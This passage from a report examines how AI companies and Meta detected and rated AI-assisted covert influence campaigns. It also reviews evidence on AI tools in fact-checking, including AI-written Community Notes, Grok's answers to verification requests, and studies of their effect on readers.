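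| Fabricated news for rural Bangladesh | Internal investigation | 3 |
| Impersonation and propaganda by an exiled Iranian opposition group | Internal investigation | 2 |
| Mass-produced political tweets in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Internal investigation | 3 |

Tips matter because no company sees a whole campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators combine AI models with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. Published reports can also serve as tips. OpenAI's October update, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), credits an Anthropic report with helping the company link an operation to one it had disrupted the year before.

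Operators also give themselves away by using AI for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The reports gave OpenAI the operators' own account of the campaign. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a different campaign whose operators had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how they tried to stay hidden.

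The Russian reports described a front organisation, the Social Research Center, which had recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the center's published material seemed to be the researchers' own original research. A detector of machine-written text would therefore have found little to flag on its website.

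Researchers found the fox8 botnet, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts, by searching Twitter for the phrase "as an AI language model". ChatGPT often used this phrase when it declined a request, and the botnet's software had posted some of these refusals by mistake. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* reports that existing detectors could not reliably tell the accounts from human ones. The phrase search misses botnets whose operators filter out such refusals before posting.

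Outsiders sometimes notice that something is wrong without using any software. In April 2026 a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode received an interview request from a reporter at the news site *The Wire by Acutus*. The reporter offered only written questions and used a generic email address, and searches found no sign of such a person at the site. In Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Tyler Johnston concludes that the reporter was a bot and that AI had generated the site. Johnston also alleges that a campaign group backed by OpenAI appears to be funding the site.

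### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute described itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. Two companies investigated it in 2026, and each saw a different part of the campaign.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators looking into AI-generated social media posts found a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and asked mostly for comments in English, with no linguistic clues to the operators' nationality. The posts appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and many of them promoted articles on an institute's website.

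The website, whose domain dated from February 2025, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to these experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Researchers say the institute falsely claimed them as affiliates (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*).

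The site also published reports that attacked Western countries and a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. One article called a German government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so the text was probably machine-translated from Russian or a related language. OpenAI's models had not written the articles or the country reports. Investigators found the website through the prompts, but most of the evidence that it was fake came from reading the site itself.

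OpenAI shared what it knew with Meta, which removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. About 200 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and about 200 followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators had spent around $6,400 on advertising, or about $16 per follower.

Meta also found parts of the campaign that OpenAI had not described. On Instagram, the operators had used AI to create fictitious analysts, journalists and former officials, with profile photos and videos of them talking to the camera. They had also placed research papers by invented authors on real academic sites.

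Both companies traced the operators to Russia, but neither named an organisation. Meta started from OpenAI's information, so its conclusion is not fully independent, although it could check its own records of accounts and payments. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not establish how they were connected to the operators.

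The campaign did better on Telegram, where its channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, so Meta's figures alone understate its audience.

### Does behavioural detection still work?

Meta's August report describes nine networks in separate case studies, including the one behind the Burke Institute. The table leaves out two Facebook groups (one had about 400 followers, and Meta gives no figure for the other) and combines Facebook and Instagram accounts. Followers of Pages and of Instagram accounts may overlap, so adding the two columns could count some people twice.

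| Origin and main targets | Accounts and Pages removed | Page followers | Instagram followers | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain; France and West and Central Africa | 14 and 24 | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |
| Israel; eight countries | 1,259 and 4 | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |
| Iran; Africa | 34 and 13 | 12,800 | 4,200 | Not given |
| Russia; Hungary | 6 and 4 | 15,200 | None removed | $1,400 |
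| Russia; the West (Burke Institute) | 15 and 9 | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria; Europe and the US | 88 and 0 | None removed | 500 | Not given |
| Russia; Europe, Middle East and Africa | 16 and 24 | 64,600 | None removed | $27,600 |
| Iran; Azerbaijan | 111 and 7 | 23,600 | 77,200 | Not given |
| Iran; United States | 35 and 0 | None removed | 79,400 | Not given |

Meta found that operators had used generative AI in every network it described. Some used it only for profile photos, while others automated the production of text, images and video. Meta said that a year earlier, operators had only occasionally used AI to generate content, and those that did were mainly the best-resourced ones.

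Meta nevertheless concludes that behavioural detection remains effective, because it identified the networks through behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts. This is plausible, since better writing does not change where an operator logs in, who pays for an advertisement or when a group of accounts acts. For example, the operators of the network aimed at Hungary renamed dormant Pages at the same time, just before their campaign began, and some accounts in the Ukrainian and Bulgarian network posted identical stories in very quick succession.

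The report contains much less evidence that such signals led to the discoveries. Only four of the nine case studies mention how Meta found the network. Three refer to Meta's own investigations but don't include what prompted the discovery. In the fourth, on the Burke Institute, the lead came from OpenAI. Details like the renamed Pages could have been the first clue, or investigators could have noticed them later.

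A list of successes also cannot show how many campaigns the method missed. The nine case studies would be the same whether Meta had caught nine of ten networks on its platforms (90% recall) or nine of 90 (10% recall). These case studies do show that using AI is not enough to hide a campaign, but that is a weaker conclusion than Meta's.

### Doppelganger

Meta first reported on Doppelganger in 2022 and calls it the most persistent covert Russian influence operation it tracks. The campaign became known for imitation websites, which its operators keep replacing. Meta attributes it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations company, and to ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government. The US Department of Justice has also linked both to the campaign's early infrastructure.

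By late 2024, Doppelganger was flooding Meta's platforms with crude advertisements, mostly images with a little text and no links. Meta says its systems usually block them before anyone sees them. In late January 2026 the advertisements stopped for more than a month. They resumed in March, this time targeting Hungary shortly before its election. In late May they targeted France and Germany again.

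Meanwhile, the organisations behind Doppelganger set up smaller campaigns with different methods. One supported a party in Armenia's June 2026 election, partly through AI-generated people who addressed Armenians abroad. Another ran opinion polls with leading questions in Moldova and then advertised the results as reliable statistics. GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, had already flagged the fictitious research institute behind those polls. Meta removed 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages and 13 Instagram accounts in the Armenian case. It also removed 69 Facebook accounts, 58 Pages, 3 groups and 14 Instagram accounts in a wider campaign that included the Moldovan polls.

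Meta argues that its enforcement forced the operators to change and made their campaigns worse. The timing fits this, but new clients or new orders could also explain the change. The smaller campaigns are also harder to recognise than thousands of similar advertisements. Meta itself writes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them".

Operators across these cases hide their location, prepare accounts long before they need them and hire outsiders. Meta found about 575,000 mostly inactive accounts in Pakistan, apparently created to be sold or used later. It reported them under fraud, but a stock of older accounts would also help an influence operation, since many detectors treat new accounts as suspicious. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) mentions Russian operations that used freelance social media managers who did not know who they were working for.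 They were real people, so a search for fake identities could easily have missed them.

### How much of the work AI does

None of these cases matches the self-directing swarms that researchers have simulated. Meta says it has not yet seen operators use agents extensively at scale, although several campaigns had automated large parts of their routine work.

The network from Israel, which Meta believes worked for several clients, used an AI company's programming interface to write comments automatically. Clusters of fake accounts then posted the comments under the network's main accounts to make them look popular. The operators called this system "Mother-Child".

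Anthropic found that one person using 29 Claude accounts had automated most of a fake news operation in Bangladesh. A program prompted Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. The operator then had the text turned into audio and video, and a second program scheduled the videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. The operator generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. Once running, the system needed little supervision. However, it followed a fixed procedure, and Anthropic does not report that it adjusted to audience response.

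The Iranian opposition case came closer to a campaign run by AI agents. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled group. Several people shared an agent that kept approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts in long-term memory files, which let it produce content without a person directing each session. The operators had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style and hold live conversations with the activist's contacts. A committee still approved material, and managers reviewed it.

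Investigators also use AI agents. In an online discussion, OpenAI staff described using them, along with the company's coding tool Codex, to find suspicious patterns and carry out more investigations. OpenAI has not published error rates for this work, so it is unclear how often the agents flag innocent users.

### The Breakout Scale

Companies often rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which classifies them by how far their content has moved beyond the accounts that started them. Ben Nimmo, now principal investigator at OpenAI, devised the scale in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank.

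| Category | How far the content spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Political tweets in Kenya |
| 2 | More communities or platforms, but little sign of real people spreading it | The 70 fake news sites |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some uptake by real audiences | The Burke Institute, at the low end |
| 4 | Beyond social media, for example into the press or radio | Radio content in the Central African Republic |
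| 5 | A celebrity or other prominent person amplifies it | The Russian campaign in Latin America |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or contains a call for violence | None of these cases |

The Russian campaign in Latin America was the first OpenAI had placed in Category 5. The operators reported that in May 2026 they had impersonated an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. After a Polish report on the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera.

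According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI did not simply accept their version. The news reports show that at least one event took place and that a politician reacted, but not that the fake email caused the event or that anyone's opinion of Ukraine changed.

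OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. It concludes that operations that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. The Iranian campaign from October 2026 used both methods. Its operators used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2.

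This pattern is partly a result of how the scale works. An article in a small magazine can reach Category 4 even if hardly anyone reads it, because it has moved into another medium. OpenAI gave the same rating to an operation from China that had planted articles in Latin American media, even though OpenAI could not establish how many people had read them. It also thought the operators might have paid to publish some of them. Some of the Iranian articles appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, a US news site, where anyone can post without prior review. An outlet's follower count also measures only its potential readers.

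Companies do not always apply the categories consistently. Anthropic put the Malaysian operation in Category 2 because it used several platforms but showed no sign of reaching real communities. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because matching videos had appeared on several platforms, even though Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. By the standard used for Malaysia, the Bangladeshi operation would also have been in Category 2.

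Follower counts are also unreliable. OpenAI describes an X account called Focus Lens News that had 17,000 followers. The account had posted for three days in 2014 under another name, then posted nothing until 2024. The operators had probably taken over someone else's account, in which case its followers had never chosen to follow Focus Lens News.

### Missing campaigns and mistaken removals

Platform reports share the bias of takedown data towards careless operators. AI companies' reports also favour operators who describe their work to a chatbot.

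In principle, two companies could estimate how many campaigns they had both missed by searching independently and comparing their lists. If one found 20 campaigns, the other found 15 and five were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The two lists would contain 30 different campaigns, leaving about 30 undiscovered. But companies share tips, as OpenAI did with Meta over the Burke Institute. This helps them catch campaigns, but it also increases the overlap between their lists, which would make the estimate too low. Companies also see different parts of the internet, which can also distort the estimate.

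Mistaken removals are even harder to count. Meta does not publish a false positive rate for the networks it removes. If it mistook a group of sincere activists for an influence operation, it would report the removal as a success unless someone outside the company recognised the group. Meta publishes domains and other indicators that outsiders can check, but not the login records that many attributions rely on. Confidence in an attribution should be higher where others have reached the same conclusion from their own evidence. In the Central African case, All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

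Companies also have an interest in the results. Meta is assessing its own defences, and OpenAI and Anthropic are reporting misuse of their own products. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Some of their posts criticised data centres. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI is not neutral, because it wants to build data centres in the US, but adds that the company did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving public opposition to them. OpenAI gave the two campaigns low ratings, 1 and 2, which counts against the suspicion that it was exaggerating the threat.

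A campaign may have low reach because it was ineffective or because a company removed it before it could grow. Meta says that campaigns it took down in Poland and Belarus in late 2025 had not built real audiences because it removed them early. Anthropic gives the same explanation for the 70 fake news sites. But the operators set up those sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations that it disrupted from December onwards, so they had several months and thousands of articles to attract readers. The Burke Institute's website was about a year and a half old when OpenAI exposed it, and the operators had paid for advertising, yet their Facebook Pages had only about 200 followers. Weak appeal explains the low reach of these two campaigns at least as well as early removal does.

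## Automated fact-checking in use, and its effect on readers

The benchmark systems described earlier take a claim and return a verdict without human help. In everyday use, people often do part of the fact-checking themselves, and which part depends on the tool.

| Where | What software does | Who decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Newsrooms | Finds claims and spots repeats | Professional fact-checkers |
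| Community Notes on X | Drafts notes, alongside volunteers | Volunteers, who rate the notes |
| Chatbot replies on X | Searches, judges and answers | The chatbot |

### Newsroom tools

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, says more than 40 organisations in 30 countries use its software, Full Fact AI, every day. On a typical weekday, the software processes about a third of a million sentences. It matches claims to earlier fact-checks and scores new ones by how much they deserve checking. Each morning it lists the highest-scoring claims by topic.

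Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* describes a case in which an AI tool flagged a news story about a study of prostate cancer screening, and people then established what was wrong with the story. A fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and alerted a newspaper. The newspaper then corrected its coverage.

Full Fact also offered its tools to American newsrooms before the 2026 midterm elections, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's newsletter. Other tools rely more on human input. Fact-checkers in different countries share their findings through Iberifier, a claim database developed by the Spanish organisation Maldita.es, according to the website Hive Mind.

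The clearest evidence of a benefit is a survey of Arab fact-checking organisations in Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking*. Before they had Full Fact's tools, only one organisation typically spent less than an hour a day on media monitoring. Afterwards, eight could extract claims from interviews and speeches in under an hour. These are users' own estimates, published by the maker of the tools. They measure time saved, not how many important claims the software missed.

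A PoliticsHome article on the tool also describes AI as relieving fact-checkers of monitoring and finding claims. Full Fact leaves the verdict to people and expects them to review whatever the software produces. Many researchers have instead concentrated on automating the verdict. AVeriTeC and similar benchmarks score systems on the verdicts they reach, the step newsrooms have been least willing to automate.

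Fact-checkers might accept more help with verdicts if they could check the software's work. Those interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) wanted explanations that trace how a system reached its answer, point to specific evidence, and make uncertainty and gaps clear, none of which a "true" or "false" label does on its own.

### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes lets volunteers on X attach corrections to other people's posts. A volunteer proposes a short note with sources, and other volunteers rate it. X displays the note only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. In 2025, Meta ended its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States and introduced a similar system. Most of the research on these systems covers X, which publishes its notes and ratings.

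*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. According to an early analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes displayed each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of displayed notes, according to the news site Indicator.

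The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, which SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, developed. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how it works:

1. It receives posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok something like "is this true?"
2. A model predicts whether each post is likely to end up with a displayed note, and the system drops most of the unlikely ones.
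3. Two versions of Grok search the web and X, then draft a note or decline to write one.
4. Other models filter the drafts. One predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, and another checks that any picture or video in the post matches the one in the note's source.
5. Once volunteers start rating a note, a further model checks the ratings every minute. It deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

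People's ratings still determine which notes X displays, but software filters which notes they can rate. The filters mostly predict whether people will approve of a note rather than whether it is accurate, so they could remove a correct note that one political side dislikes before many people have rated it.

### How often X displays AI notes

Two outside studies seem to disagree about whether AI notes do better than human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* analysed all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 written by AI. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built their own AI note writer, ran it on X for three months, and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

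| Study | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |

AI does better in the R Street comparison partly because the two groups write about different posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, while volunteers can write about any post, including much cryptocurrency spam. X also never displays notes that describe a post as not misleading, which made up about 18% of the human notes. Leaving these notes out would raise the human figure only to about 10.8%, so this rule explains little of the gap.

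In Li and Bakker's study, the bias instead favoured human notes. When a post had both a human and an AI note, the human note usually came first, because X did not release posts to AI writers until enough users had flagged them. Human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, and X's algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

Li and Bakker scored individual ratings as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". Among politically moderate raters, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. In ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still had a slightly higher average score. Raters also tended to consider them less opinionated and better sourced. But the AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which matters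 for campaigns that rely on fabricated images and video.

Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026, when AI was writing far more notes, 8% to 11% of the Community Writer's first attempts succeeded, counted per post. That is well below the 18% in the R Street data. The two figures cover different writers, but one would expect a drop as AI writers move from the most obvious cases to harder ones.

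None of these three studies measures how often the notes are correct. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but that research came out before X allowed AI to write notes.

### Speed and supply

AI has made notes quicker to write. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. However, it cannot start until a post reaches one of its lists, and half of the posts on the largest and fastest list were already more than three hours old when they arrived.

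Raters then have to evaluate the note. In the R Street data, the median time from writing to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The published rates imply that only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes received a verdict of either kind. Writing more notes will not increase that share unless more people rate them or the writers choose better posts to write notes on.

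The total number of displayed notes has still grown. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number has risen 86% since AI writers arrived. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no note proposed by a human, which suggests that AI is covering posts volunteers would have missed, although some volunteers may have seen an AI note and decided not to write their own.

AI note writers and volunteers can't easily do without professional fact-checkers. Reuters, Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact were among the sources that AI notes cited most often. If platforms stop paying for fact-checking and fewer organisations do it, the notes that replaced it will have fewer sources to cite.

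### Asking a chatbot

Users on X can also tag Grok under a post and get a public answer within seconds, with no vote by human raters. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that 17.8% were requests to verify something. About three-quarters of users in the sample tagged Grok only once. The answers usually reached few people besides the person who asked.

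Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests that users made to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. They had professional fact-checkers rate a sample of the posts. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite later figures from the same project, based on a larger sample.

| Comparison | Posts | Agreement |
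|---|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity | All posts that both rated | 52.6% |
| Grok and fact-checkers | 100 | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and fact-checkers | 100 | 57.7% |
| Fact-checkers with one another | 100 | 64.0% |
| Grok 3 and fact-checkers, later figures | 188 | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers with one another, later figures | 188 | 59.3% |

In the later figures, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker almost as often as two fact-checkers agreed with each other. But the fact-checkers disagreed on four posts in ten, so agreement with one of them is a weak test of accuracy. The chatbots gave opposite ratings, one true and the other false, to 13.6% of the posts they had both rated.

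Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. They had Perplexity assess a sample of the posts, and it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. These rates are not comparable with the earlier figure of 52.6%, because they exclude posts on which Grok gave a mixed verdict and claims that Perplexity could not resolve. Disagreement is most likely in those cases.

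Of the posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Community Notes cannot confirm to readers that a post is true, because it displays only notes that call a post misleading, though volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample. Only 3.3% of the posts that users asked Grok about had a displayed note, whereas Wack and Warren recovered an answer from Grok for 83% of the requests about those posts.

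Grok's answers often don't meet fact-checkers' standards for an explanation. Only 30% named or linked to a source, 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

Chatbots may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. According to Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their previous trend in the three months after Grok's launch on X. The timing alone does not prove that Grok was the cause, since something else could have happened in the same period.

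### Breaking news

A chatbot that searches the web has the least information to draw on when a story is new. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 of Grok's posts from the first days of the conflict in June 2025. One AI-generated video, supposedly showing a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv, had over 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies.

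Grok's replies contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. Some called the video fabricated, while others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, or blamed an earlier missile attack for the damage. Before X displayed a Community Note on the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok began citing the note about a minute after the note's earliest known appearance, and its accuracy improved, although some later replies still treated the footage as real.

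Accurate news reports made Grok's answers about another fake video, which showed collapsing buildings, worse. Grok found reports of strikes on Tel Aviv from outlets such as CNN and treated them as evidence that the video was real, although they confirmed only that strikes had taken place.

Human fact-checks also fed into Grok's answers during the 2026 war in Iran. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted 560 Grok replies between 28 February and 8 April that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker. Many concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab; Factnameh had traced disputed footage to the school. The count does not measure whether the answers were correct, and ASL19 notes that Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material. Fact-checking organisations that block AI companies' web crawlers can keep their corrections out of chatbots' answers.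 In a survey ASL19 cites, 14.6% of these organisations blocked the crawlers and 22.6% did not know whether they did.

X now displays notes drafted by Grok, so a reply from Grok may cite a note that another version of Grok wrote. Volunteers will have approved the note, but its agreement with the reply is not independent confirmation.

### Tests of newer chatbots

In February, Full Fact (2026) began asking chatbots about claims just before publishing its own fact-checks of them, and again afterwards. In five months it recorded 39 major errors by three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok. Of these, 33 came before publication, mostly about images or video, and six came afterwards. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real, then corrected themselves once the fact-check was online. Grok corrected a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani,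 the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so its list shows what kinds of mistake occur but not how often. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website gave correct answers about the same claims. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer interface and supplied links to posts rather than the images. A chatbot that could not open the image would have had to answer from the surrounding text alone.

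NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six popular chatbots debunked false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time on average. In July 2026, NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked the chatbots 30 questions about 15 of these stories, and half of the questions assumed that the story was true. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots corrected the premise.

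They also left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, whose first page of results sometimes contained nothing relevant except the false story. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to challenge the false story most of the time, while Google's debunked most of the stories.

Every story in this test was false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The questions were also in English. For *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools on ten false claims that favoured China. The tools repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. NewsGuard attributes the gap to the different sources and systems the tools rely on in each language.

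### What fact-checks from AI do to readers

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and gave some participants fact-checks written by ChatGPT. These did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but fact-checks written by humans did.

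The study often serves as proof that even an accurate model fails to help, but ChatGPT was accurate only on the false headlines. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, gives the model's error rates, and they work out as follows:

| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 false headlines | 20 true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | 3 |
| Unsure or wrong | 2 | 17 (13 unsure, 4 wrong) |

It was right about 21 of the 40 headlines, no better than guessing, which makes the lack of an overall benefit much less surprising.

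An earlier version of the paper, *Fact-checking information generated by a large language model* (2023), reports that people became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had labelled false, and more likely to believe false headlines on which its verdict was uncertain. The second finding rests on at most two headlines, so it may not apply to others. In another condition, participants could choose whether to see the fact-checks. Those who chose to see them were more likely to share both true and false news, though people who ask for a fact-check may differ from those who don't.

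Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, found that people relied too heavily on the model when its explanation was wrong. A fluent explanation can make a wrong verdict more persuasive, so explanations protect readers only if they make errors easier to spot.

Newer experiments have had better results. Renault and colleagues showed chatbot fact-checks to some of the 1,592 Americans in their experiment, and these participants' beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checks. However, when participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, their reaction depended on their political party, which did not happen with Perplexity.

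*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) let participants question a live chatbot, which helped them, whereas ChatGPT had not helped participants in DeVerna and colleagues' study. The 2026 study suggests three reasons: its chatbot was set up for fact-checking and could search the web, its headlines were all less than six months old, and participants could ask follow-up questions instead of reading a screenshot. Because all three changed at once, comparing the studies can't show how much of the improvement came from better technology.

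Wrong verdicts still swayed people in the newer experiment. If a correct verdict moves a reader's belief ten points towards the truth and a wrong one moves it ten points away, a chatbot that is right 60% of the time would improve beliefs by two points on average. One that is right 90% of the time would improve them by eight because it misleads fewer readers, but it would still move each of those readers ten points away from the truth. Readers may even trust it more because it is usually right, which would make its remaining errors more harmful.

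Errors on true claims deserve as much attention as errors on false ones. Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 articles that found people are worse at recognising true news than false news. They also cite experiments in which fact-checks and media-literacy lessons also made people doubt accurate information. A chatbot that confirms accurate posts could reduce this problem, but one that casts doubt on true headlines as often as ChatGPT did in the 2024 study would make it worse.

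AI can also change beliefs through conversation instead of verdicts on claims. Bobek and colleagues cite experiments in which personalised dialogues with AI substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) extends this work to groups, in an experiment with 1,265 people who could change whom they were connected to.

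Experiments show readers the fact-check, but a platform may never do so. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after X attached a Community Note. The note took hours to appear, so earlier readers saw the post without it. Grok answers much sooner, but mostly to people who already doubted a post enough to ask.

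## Studies of agreement on contested claims

Researchers usually measure an automated fact-checker's accuracy by how often its verdicts match people's. On a contested claim, this method can therefore count a verdict as wrong even if many professionals would have given it.

### Why careful people disagree

Disagreement has four main causes, and better software would help with some of them more than others.

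**Evidence is missing.** In April 2021 a rumour spread that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fact-checking site Snopes called the rumour "unproven" and that PolitiFact called it false three days later. A better model could find evidence that a weaker search had missed, but if nobody had published any yet, its best answer would also be "unproven".

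The evidence on a contested claim can change after a fact-check is published. In September 2020 PolitiFact published a fact-check on the origin of COVID-19, citing researchers who said that the virus could not have been manipulated. It withdrew the article in May 2021 because more experts had come to dispute that claim. A better model might have detected the change sooner, but in September it would have had no data on what experts would think the following May.

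Some claims are worded vaguely or rely on implication. *DIS2DIS* (Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, 2025) gives the example "The king of Cambodia does have power". The constitution gives the king no political power, but a revered king had great influence on the government. A better model could list the possible meanings and check each one, but it could not tell which one the speaker meant if the context gave no clue.

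Some disputes over contested claims are about values. For example, people may disagree about whether "the national debt is dangerously high" even if they agree on its size. Better economic models might improve forecasts of the debt's effects, but how much risk is acceptable also depends on how much people value whatever the borrowing pays for, and evidence can't settle how much they should value it. Lee and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which American fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

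Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos asked annotators to correct the claim "Gold is the highest an album can go", using a passage that listed platinum, multi-platinum and finally diamond awards. About 15% changed "gold" to "platinum" and 6% to "multi-platinum", probably because they stopped reading once they had seen enough to reject the original claim. A better model would avoid this error.

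The claims in *DIS2DIS* come from AmbiFC, a dataset that Glockner and colleagues published in 2024 to study disagreement among annotators. According to Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, that work traced much of the disagreement to ambiguous language. For example, the claim "you can get held back in 7th grade" does not mention a country, and it is true in Germany but not in Norway. The work also found that agreement was related to the kind of inference a claim required. The annotators judged each claim against evidence they were given, so the study shows little about how often people disagree because they have found different evidence.

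### The debate over political fact-checking

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that fact-checkers treat facts as unambiguous and so leave no room for genuine political debate about them. They objected to two practices in particular:

- **Giving one rating to several facts.** An example would be "Crime doubled because the mayor cut the police budget", which makes claims about crime, the budget and the connection between them. A rating of "half true" would not show which half was true.
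- **Rating predictions.** Barack Obama promised Americans, "If you like your health care plan, you can keep it." PolitiFact rated this true in 2008 and named it Lie of the Year in 2013, according to an opinion piece on the website IVN. In 2008 the promise concerned a future reform, so no evidence could yet have shown whether Obama would keep it.

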